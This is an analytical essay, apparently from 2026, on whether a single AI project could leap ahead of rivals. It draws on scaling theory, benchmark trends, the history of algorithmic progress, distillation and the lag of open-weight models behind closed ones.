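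*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents trained in one setting usually do better in others too, but not nearly as well as in the one they trained in. For example, it links a simulated shop with a question-answering task, both of which depend on good searching.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also tested whether training gave their Qwen model new abilities or just made it better at using those it had. They let it try each problem 1,024 times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right.

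Before training on mathematics and coding, the model solved 20 per cent of a set of programming problems with one attempt and 63 per cent with 1,024. After training, it solved 32 per cent with one attempt but only 60 per cent with 1,024. It had become more reliable, but it couldn't solve a wider range of problems. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, training did widen the range, raising the share solved with 1,024 attempts from 34 to 67 per cent.

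(The researchers did the same with a mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. That result means less, because a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would find the right answer about 64 per cent of the time.)

They then compared the methods the model used before and after training on mathematics alone. Across 16 answers to the same question, the untrained model used an average of 3.2 different methods, and the trained model used 2.7. About one in eight of the trained model's answers used a method that did not appear in the untrained model's 16, though the untrained model might have used some of these methods if it had made more attempts.

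The researchers conclude that training on one subject mainly changes which methods a model tends to use in others. This helps when those methods suit the new task and hurts when they don't. If they're right, much of the transfer in these experiments comes from abilities the model already had. Such gains can be broad and take little training, but they stop once the model reliably performs as well as it already could. Other developers with equally good models can get the same gains.

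### Many skills from one procedure

A model may acquire most of its separate skills during early training, when it learns to predict text. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggested that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which they called *quanta*. In their model, a network either has a given skill or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used skills first.

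They wanted to explain why language models' *loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, falls along a smooth curve as developers make the models larger and train them on more text. The smoothness seems odd if the models are learning separate skills one at a time.

Suppose that the skill ranked *k* is used with a frequency proportional to *k*^−(*α*+1). If *α* is 0.5, the most common skill is used 1,000 times as often as the hundredth. Suppose also that each missing skill costs the same amount whenever the model needs it. A model that has learned the first *n* skills still pays for all the others, so its remaining loss is proportional to:

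Σ *k*^−(*α*+1), for all *k* greater than *n*

When *n* is large, an integral gives a good approximation:

∫ *k*^−(*α*+1) d*k*, from *n* to infinity = *n*^−*α*/*α*

The remaining loss therefore falls as *n*^−*α*. With *α* at 0.5, doubling the number of skills multiplies it by 2^−0.5, or about 0.71, which is a cut of 29 per cent. To halve it, the model needs four times as many skills. (All of this concerns the loss above a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly.)

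A model that already has 10,000 skills reduces its remaining loss by only about 0.005 per cent when it learns one more. Each skill may appear suddenly, but the steps are too small to see on a graph of total loss. Smooth improvement is therefore what we might expect from many small pieces, even though the model learns them all through a single training procedure.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on artificial problems they built from separate skills. For real language models, they used a computer to group the models' predictions that would change the network's connections in similar ways. Some groups looked like recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The frequencies roughly followed the predicted curve, but the researchers called this tentative.

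Later work has found the model useful but incomplete. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it accurately predicts how loss falls as networks get larger but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training. A rival "domino" model, in which learning one skill triggers learning the next, seems to fit published results better on this point. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the idea of quanta to explain why larger networks need more varied text. Repeating the same text doesn't add examples of rare skills that the text lacks.

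Quanta are also compatible with transfer. Mathematics and coding might both use a skill for keeping track of several conditions, much as two tests in Thomson's theory share some of their elements. Practice in one could then help with the other. But practice in one subject should help very little with another that shares few of its skills.

### What researchers find inside networks

Researchers have found many parts inside language models that they can change separately. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers identified millions of *features* in one version of Claude. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a particular concept. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost every answer.

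But many features help with more than one task. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers asked a later version of Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used many of the same features for smallness and for opposites in all three languages, then used different ones to answer in each language. A larger model shared more of its features between languages than a smaller one. A feature that helped the model add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also became active when it worked out the year of a journal from its volume number.

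There may be an even more widely shared system. According to *global workspace* theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic, but a small amount of information becomes available to many systems at once, so a person can talk about it and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that Claude has something similar.

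They found it with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the model's internal activity affects what it later writes, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it hasn't mentioned them. The researchers say these concepts make up a small shared space that the model uses for reporting, deliberate reasoning and other flexible tasks, while most of its processing happens elsewhere.

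The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the theory for human brains. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), their commentary on the paper, explains that the shared space lies in a band of layers in the middle of the network. They aren't entirely independent reviewers, because they discussed the work with one of its authors while it was in progress, and it changed partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and adds that the finding doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

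A workspace would fit Yudkowsky's picture of a few mechanisms that serve every task. It would also fit Hanson's many modules, because a workspace needs specialised systems to share information with. The chance of a leap depends on whether a better workspace would make a model better at everything, which these studies don't test. Claude's workspace formed during training rather than being designed, so developers may not have a simple way to build a better one.

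### A part outside the model

Developers can also improve the *harness*, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and steps. This can make a big difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. Players have to explore each game to work out its rules and goal, and people can solve all of them.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from September 2026 tests of the model with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's features for long tasks, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compress long conversations. The best score was 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter.

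| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did much better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Using the standard harness is a bit like playing chess when you have to leave the room after every move and start again from your notes. A good player would lose a lot of time and probably some games. In the games Astra solved both ways, it used 49 per cent fewer tokens with the adapter.

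The newer model also raised the score. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 7.8 per cent with the standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Replacing Sol with Astra in the same harness added 55 points, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. Many news reports compared Sol's 7.8 per cent with Astra's 99.9 and attributed the whole difference to the model.

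A harness is a module in the ordinary sense, because developers can replace it without retraining the model. A small change to it can greatly improve performance, but only if the model is already good enough to use it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and compressing conversations had roughly tripled the company's scores. Tripling a score as low as Sol's would still leave most of the benchmark unsolved. The benchmark's games also have fixed rules and clear endings, so a harness might help much less with open-ended work.

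### A simple learner with complicated content

A simple learning method, such as the one used to train a language model, can produce content made of an enormous number of pieces. The method and the content have very different effects on whether one project could leap ahead.

Suppose that two companies each have a model with 10,000 skills and that *α* is 0.5. The first company buys training material to teach its model the next 100 skills, which reduces the remaining loss by about 0.5 per cent. The second company discovers a method that needs only half as many examples to learn any skill. If the number of examples of each skill is what limits learning, its model now learns about 15,900 skills from the same text, and the remaining loss falls by 21 per cent. The first company would have to add nearly 6,000 skills to match that.

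One AI project could therefore leap ahead even if intelligence is made of many pieces, but the simplicity of today's learning methods doesn't show that a much better method exists.

Extra content could still matter more than the loss suggests, because the loss weights skills only by how often they come up in text. Chip design comes up rarely, but a company whose model was much better at it than anyone else's would have a valuable advantage. A model that was much better at AI research might also help its developer find a better learner.

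A better learning method takes time to produce new skills, because the team first has to train a new model with it. To teach the model skills that people have never written down, such as how to run a particular factory, the team also has to collect experience for it to learn from.

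## Has AI progress come in a few large steps or many small ones?

A better learning method could be worth more than thousands of new skills, so it matters how often researchers find one. Some people think AI has advanced through a few breakthroughs, with many minor refinements in between. Others think it has advanced steadily through small improvements, only a few of which the public hears about.

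### Measuring lumpiness

One way to measure lumpiness is to work out how much of the total progress comes from the largest advance. Suppose a field makes 1,000 advances whose sizes follow a *power law*. The smallest possible advance has a size of 1, and the share of advances larger than *x* is:

*x*^−*a*

If the exponent, *a*, is 2, one advance in 100 is larger than 10. If *a* is 0.5, nearly one in three is.

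About *k* of the 1,000 advances should be at least as large as the one ranked *k*, so that advance typically has a size of about (1,000/*k*)^(1/*a*). Adding up these sizes gives the following shares of total progress:

| Exponent | Largest advance | Ten largest | Hundred largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 30% |
| 1 | 13% | 39% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 94% | Over 99% |

With an exponent of 2, the largest advance averages about 3 per cent of the total, slightly more than the typical figure, because a few lucky fields get a giant. (The average advance has a size of 2, so the total is about 2,000, and the largest averages √(1,000π), or 56.)

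With an exponent of 0.5, the total averages only about twice the largest advance. If the largest has a size of *m*, the other 999 have an average size of √*m*, so the total divided by the largest averages:

1 + 999/√*m*

Over many such fields, 1/√*m* averages 1/1,001, so the answer is almost exactly 2. A single discovery is then worth about as much as the other 999 combined, and whoever makes it is far ahead.

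Gains in AI usually multiply instead of adding up. Two changes that each halve the computing power a task needs will together cut it to a quarter. Researchers use logarithms to compare such gains fairly, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition.

### Hanson's citation test

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. He reasoned that larger advances attract more citations, so if machine learning had been much lumpier than, say, chemistry, its citations should be spread more unequally among papers. The physicist Filippo Radicchi and two colleagues had reported in 2008 that if you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the results follow nearly the same curve in most fields. Hanson expected to find no big difference for machine learning.

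He thought a single spectacular result like AlphaGo Zero shouldn't change anyone's mind much, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. Two in a row would be stronger evidence.

Nobody appears to have published Hanson's comparison for recent machine-learning papers, or for AI patents, which he suggested looking at next. This is a little surprising, since the data are easy to get.

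A result in his favour would suggest that AI is no lumpier than other fields, but AI could still produce some very large advances, because the ordinary citation curve is already very unequal. On the curve that Radicchi's team found, the top tenth of papers get about 44 per cent of the citations, and the most cited of 1,000 papers gets about 2 per cent. That is close to the first row of the table above.

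Hanson himself cautioned that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Suppose the best paper in one field is a thousand times as important as the runner-up, while in another field it is only twice as important. If researchers cite the best paper most and the second-best next, both fields will produce the same curve. Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence. It seems fairly plausible, though, because a citation counts the same whether a paper depends entirely on an earlier discovery or mentions it in passing. By a 2014 count, the most-cited scientific paper describes a way to measure the amount of protein in a solution. The method was useful to a great many laboratories, but few people would call it the largest advance ever made.

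Some of Hanson's readers objected that companies hide their best work, so it never gets cited. He replied that the excitement about machine learning rested on published results, so those were the right results to test. That was a good answer in 2018, but it's weaker now that the leading companies publish so little about how they train their models.

### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures jumps directly, by the number of years by which an advance beat the previous trend. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, or a 95-year jump.

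The group examined 38 trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. It found jumps of at least ten years' progress in 20 of them and at least a hundred years' progress in 15. Many of these jumps came from patchy historical records, so the group also judged which ones clearly broke an established trend. Only ten events did so by a hundred years or more.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten jumps in technological progress: the first Egyptian pyramid, the ship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor. On average, jumps like these supplied 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend. The figure for technology in general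 is probably lower, because Grace's group chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

Some of the ten jumps are less impressive when examined closely. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it about 400 years ahead of a straight or exponential trend. But naval ships had been growing along a curve steeper than an exponential, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. It also lost money for years. The group found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend for single features of a product, such as size, compared with 0.7 for other measures.

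Transatlantic flight is a better example of how steady progress can produce a jump. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic because none of them could fly 1,600 miles. When their range reached that distance in 1919, sixteen years of improvements in speed affected the record all at once.

Only two of the trends were about AI, and neither contained a ten-year jump. Ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years above the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, but that trend covered only two years. An earlier survey by Grace, quoted in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), looked at algorithms for chess, Go, physics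 simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem. It also found that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year.

A ten-year jump is a very demanding standard for AI, however. The computing power behind notable AI models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, or more than a millionfold over ten years. A hundredfold advance would probably be enough to frighten every competitor, but at that rate it would count as a jump of only about three years.

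Some people expect a jump when someone finds the one algorithm behind intelligence, partly because they suspect that the kind of thinking needed for Go would be enough for many other tasks. AI Impacts rated this argument weak, but would change its mind if intelligence turned out to be simple even compared with other inventions, and if very simple inventions turned out to cause jumps. The ten events offer little support for the second condition, since most of them were big engineering projects.

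### Two changes and a long tail

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing power a new method needs to reach the same result. By one well-known estimate, language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. A gain that large could have come from a few big improvements rather than a long series of small ones.

To find the sources of algorithmic progress, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) trained small language models with and without well-known improvements, such as better ways to adjust the network's connections or to keep its internal numbers from growing too large. Most of the improvements raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an older design, while multiplying the separate gains predicts 21.7,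 evidently because some of the improvements do the same job.

The researchers then compared two designs in training runs of different sizes. They tested the LSTM, an older network that reads text one word at a time, against the *Transformer*, the 2017 Google design behind nearly all language models. In a small run, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach the same result, and in a larger one it needed a twenty-ninth. If the trend continued up to the budgets of 2023, it would have needed less than a three-hundredth.

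Another change also seemed to matter more at larger scales. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of their extra computing power to train larger networks. In 2022, DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as network size.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
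| Better balance between network size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the smaller improvements in the estimate | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

By this estimate, two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress, and one of them accounts for most of it. This is among the strongest evidence in this area for Yudkowsky's side.

The extrapolation is the weak point because it extends a line so far. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the largest LSTM run used fewer than 10^17 arithmetic operations, whereas the 2023 budget in the table is more than 10^22. Epoch, which seems to have used an earlier version of the paper, gives a total gain of over 20,000 at a budget about eight times larger. But the shares seem sturdier than the total, since the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the crucial slope by 25 per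 cent in each direction.

The reconstruction also falls short of the older estimate by a factor of about 6.5. If that estimate is right and the whole shortfall comes from small, untested improvements, the two large changes would still account for about 72 per cent.

### How large a jump was the Transformer?

At 2017 training budgets, the Transformer was about 77 times more efficient than the LSTM. This advantage later grew to 352-fold as developers trained larger models, without any new inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, explains that this makes the usual statistics confusing, because measured progress relative to LSTMs would have kept rising for years even if researchers had adopted the Transformer and then had no more new ideas.

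How many years of progress the 77-fold gain represents depends heavily on the comparison:

- At 4.1-fold a year, growth in computing power would match it in about 3 years.
- At 2.1-fold a year, the average rate in the reconstruction, all algorithmic progress would match it in about 6 years.
- The smaller improvements alone, which added up to 2.6-fold in 11 years, would need about 50 years.

The last figure makes the Transformer look like a leap that small improvements could never have matched, while the first suggests that a rich competitor could have caught up after a few budget increases. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers compared the Transformer with a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012, and a better-tuned LSTM might have done better.

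The Transformer didn't look like a leap at the time. Its inventors reported that it beat the best earlier systems at English-to-German translation by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, with less training. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an idea whose benefit grows with scale may look modest in a small test, so people may not recognise its value until someone pays for a large one. Some ideas might make small models worse and large ones better.

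This bears on whether a small team with one brilliant idea could leap ahead. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve an AI only while there is enough training compute to make use of them. A team with excellent algorithms but few chips would then have to buy more chips before it could get much further. This describes the two big changes so far reasonably well, but two cases are too few to establish a general rule. Byrnes expects the next big idea to work on very little hardware, and the history of the Transformer doesn't rule this out.

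### GPT-4 and the small improvements

People who build AI systems often describe progress as many small steps. In March 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive Sam Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that many pieces had to come together to make the model, and that each stage needed either new ideas or very good execution of old ones (The Singju Post, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*). He called progress a "continual exponential" and struggled to name a turning point. People often summarise his view as GPT-4 being the result of hundreds of small improvements.

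However, GPT-4 was also much larger than GPT-3. Outside estimates suggest that training it took more than 50 times as much computing power, and both models were Transformers. A sceptic could say that the hundreds of improvements made up most of the developers' work but added very little to GPT-4's abilities.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, suggest a way to reconcile the two accounts. As networks get larger, training runs fail in new ways. Numbers inside the network grow out of control or shrink to nothing, and chips run out of memory or wait for one another. Patel and Han argue that many design improvements were valuable mainly because they removed these obstacles, which let developers use more computing power. An experiment on small models barely measures this benefit, so the 12 per cent in the table is probably too low.

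In their own experiment on training text, they took a typical open model design and a typical public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on the different combinations. Over those six years, better text made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers were filtering vast scrapes of the web with programs trained to predict which pages would help a model most.

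This looks more like Hanson's picture, because better text comes from many separate efforts to collect, clean and select it. But Patel and Han warn that careful selection may matter less for larger models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Combining the best design with the best text also gave only about a 15-fold gain, far below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

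In a 2025 passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that leading companies frequently find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes find one of about 2-fold, and "every once in a while" find one of about 10-fold. He doesn't say exactly how often the tenfold improvements occur, which we would need to know to estimate the exponent.

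Amodei guessed that the total came to about fourfold a year. The essay questions this figure, since seven years at that rate would be a 16,000-fold gain, and suggests that some of it may be double-counting. For example, a company might buy more chips and find that it uses only 40 per cent of their capacity, down from 60. If its engineers get back to 60 per cent, they would record a 1.5-fold improvement, even though they had only kept the new chips from going to waste. Amodei has a great deal of experience training language models, while the essay acknowledges that its author has none.

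Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a fall of about 600-fold. The essay's rough guess is that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better training text for 8. On a log scale, none of these is more than a third of the total. These improvements all came after the Transformer, so the case fits a history of one very large step followed by many smaller ones.

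Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency differ a lot:

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself | About 1.3× |
| Patel and Han | Designs and text for small models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.57× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Algorithms at the scale of leading models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1× |
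| Amodei's guess | Ideas of all sizes at leading companies | About 4× |
| Epoch AI | All training, including better data and later stages | About 10×, but anywhere from 2× to 50× is plausible |

The lowest of these rates gives less than a 4-fold gain over five years, and the highest gives a 100,000-fold gain. Much of the disagreement is about what to include. Even a very high rate wouldn't show whether progress is lumpy, because a single change like the Transformer can raise measured efficiency every year as models grow.

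Most of the progress may have come from more computing power rather than new ideas. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that the computing power of leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry added only 7.5-fold. Companies add chips fairly steadily, so overall progress would look smooth even if good ideas were rare and each brought a large improvement. The paper also finds large differences between individual developers, but these matter more for how long a company can stay ahead.

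### Did reasoning models break the trend?

The best recent candidate for a large step is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of its first one, o1, in September 2024 and the full version that December. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a difficult American mathematics exam, compared with 12 per cent for the company's previous model.

A jump on one exam could reflect a change in only one feature, like the size of the *Great Eastern*. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a fairer test because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI designed the scale so that, in theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on it. Older scores shift slightly whenever Epoch adds new results. The scores below come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

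| Leading model | Released | Score | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | About 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | About 11.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | About 16 |

Epoch found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. At that rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-4's level to about 139.6 by the time o1 came out. The score of o1 was less than 3 points higher, which put it about four months ahead of the trend.

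The jump looks larger from a later starting point. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models of mid-2024, scored 130, only about 4 points more than GPT-4 had fifteen months earlier. At 8 points a year from there, the best score would have been just under 134 in December, so o1 was about a year ahead of that trend. Part of that lead made up for the slow progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

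A different method gives a similar estimate. According to a 2025 analysis cited by Gundlach and colleagues, the switch to early reasoning models raised scores on science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times the computing power in a model's first stage of training. At the usual rate of growth, computing power takes about a year and a half to increase that much. The new models also cost considerably more to run, because they write so much before answering.

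A change in the rate of progress may matter more than a sudden jump. Grace noticed that 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of those a jump came at about the same time. In superconductors, for example, a new family of materials suddenly raised the record temperature in 1987, and the record then rose much faster than before. Reasoning models may have been a mild version of this, since they gave developers a new way to turn computing power into better results. But Epoch's best estimate of when AI progress sped up is several months before OpenAI released o1, so reasoning models can't easily explain all of the speedup.

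GPT-6 Astra also stayed close to the trend. At 14 or 15 points a year, Astra should have scored about 165 or 166, since it was released thirteen months after GPT-5. It reached its actual score only a month or two ahead of the trend.

An index can rise smoothly even if some steps were large for the companies that took them. Reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2, so it resembles a missing part that became useful only once the other parts were good enough. The index also includes only models that outsiders can test, so it would miss a leap that a company kept secret for a few months.

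## Can a leading AI project keep its advances to itself?

A secret advance keeps a company ahead only until its rivals match it. They don't necessarily need the secret to do that, because there are several ways to benefit from someone else's work.

### Six ways for an advance to spread

| Route | What moves | What the rival still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A method | Train a new model with it |
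| Staff moves | A method, and experience of making it work | Train a new model with it |
| Open weights | A whole model | Find the chips to run it |
| Training on another model's outputs | Skills, but not the method behind them | Have a decent model of its own to train |
| Shared tools | A part | Connect it |
| Imitation | The knowledge that something is possible | Work out how to do it |

Other developers learned how to build the Transformer from a published paper, but a paper doesn't contain the skills that a model learns in training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that even if a company understood a rival's new method on the day of release, it would still have to train a model for perhaps three months to use that method.

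People who change jobs also take methods with them, and they remember what didn't work. Knowing what failed is valuable because AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments. But staff move in both directions, and the richest companies can usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese company DeepSeek.

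*Weights* are the strengths of a network's connections, so a company that releases them gives away the whole model. Anyone with enough chips can run it, study it and train it further. But they don't get the text it was trained on, and they may not get the methods needed to build its successor. Companies also tend to hold back their best work. Alibaba, for example, releases most of its models openly, but not its strongest ones.

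A company can also ask a rival's model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method usually called *distillation*. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to train smaller models from the Qwen family. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way.

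The copies come closer to the original on some tasks than on others. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 93 per cent on a mathematics test after learning from R1, which scored 97. On graduate science questions, it scored 49 per cent and R1 scored 72. A small model can apparently learn to work through a problem more easily than it can acquire all of a large model's knowledge.

Shared tools are the clearest case of developers exchanging parts. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect a model to outside programs and data, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year. The same connection to a company's calendar, for example, can now work with models from all three developers.

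Finally, a success shows everyone else that the problem can be solved. A small group of academics came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. They knew its general design but not the details, which DeepMind published the same day they published their own program. On one measure of accuracy, their program scored about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.

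The reasoning model o1 is a better test for this debate, because it was a large advance and OpenAI kept the method secret. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the idea about two weeks after the announcement.

### Trading parts or relearning lessons

Hanson expected AI systems to become similar enough to exchange what they had learned, while Yudkowsky thought it would often be easier for each system to learn the same things from data. Today's systems do both to some extent.

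Developers can trade parts between copies of the same model. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies its input by a table of numbers, *W*, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. To teach the model a new skill, a developer can leave *W* alone and train two much thinner tables, *B* with 8 columns and *A* with 8 rows. The layer then uses:

*W* + *BA*

The two thin tables hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as *W*. Anyone who has the same original model can download this *adapter*, plug it in and remove it later. That makes it a module in the full sense, and people share a great many such adapters online.

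But the adapter is useless in a model with a different *W*. Even two networks with the same design will store a skill in different places if their training started from different random numbers. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change how the network behaves. A layer with only ten units can be arranged in 3.6 million equivalent ways, and nothing in training favors one over another. This is why nobody can simply copy the weights Claude uses for chemistry into GPT.

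So skills mostly move between companies in the way Yudkowsky expected. Distillation is very close to his description of an AI relearning the lessons of a dataset, except that a rival's AI generates the dataset.

He listed this as one of the conditions for an extremely local takeoff, presumably because relearning would be a barrier, but the barrier has turned out to be fairly low. Alibaba trained the Qwen models in DeepSeek's experiment on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the 4 billion tokens from R1 added about 0.02 per cent. The models could learn a lot from so little extra data partly because they already had most of the underlying knowledge. Yudkowsky was mostly right about how skills would move, but the result looks more like the widespread sharing that Hanson expected.

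### How long the leader stays in front

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead was o1's, at just over three months.

The seven-week figure is for individual models, so a company that replaced its own best model would have stayed ahead for longer. Some of the changes may also be measurement error. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. At the recent rate of 14 or 15 points a year, its 3-point gap from first place is about ten weeks of progress.

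The gap then widened briefly. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe this score in *The Epoch Brief* as above the previous trend. Five points is about four months of progress.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. It ranked second to Fable in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Fable scored 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and the figures in Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) imply that Astra scored about 62.

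The leader is rarely ahead in everything. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when the original GPT-6 Astra took first place in September, it set a record in mathematics but was 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at robotics and at building three-dimensional scenes, but Fable knew more facts. A local takeoff needs an advance that raises ability in all areas, and these leads are narrower and smaller than that.

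### How far behind the followers are

The leading AI projects have similar budgets, so the small gaps between them don't show how fast advances reach everyone else. Open-weight models are a better guide, because anyone can use them and most of their makers have much less money. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had been four months, or 8 points on its index, behind the best closed models.

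Government testers have found somewhat longer lags. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has more recent results.

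| Tester | Model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models since January 2026 | General index | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Attack on a simulated company network | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | Several | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
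| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

AISI's range is a little generous to V4 Pro. On the simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet was seven months old when V4 Pro came out, and it wasn't the best model at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives this test less weight than the short tasks because it has few such networks.

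Public benchmarks probably make the followers look closer than they are. Epoch AI notes some evidence that makers of open-weight models prepare for well-known benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, a gap measured at four months on public benchmarks would be closer to eight.

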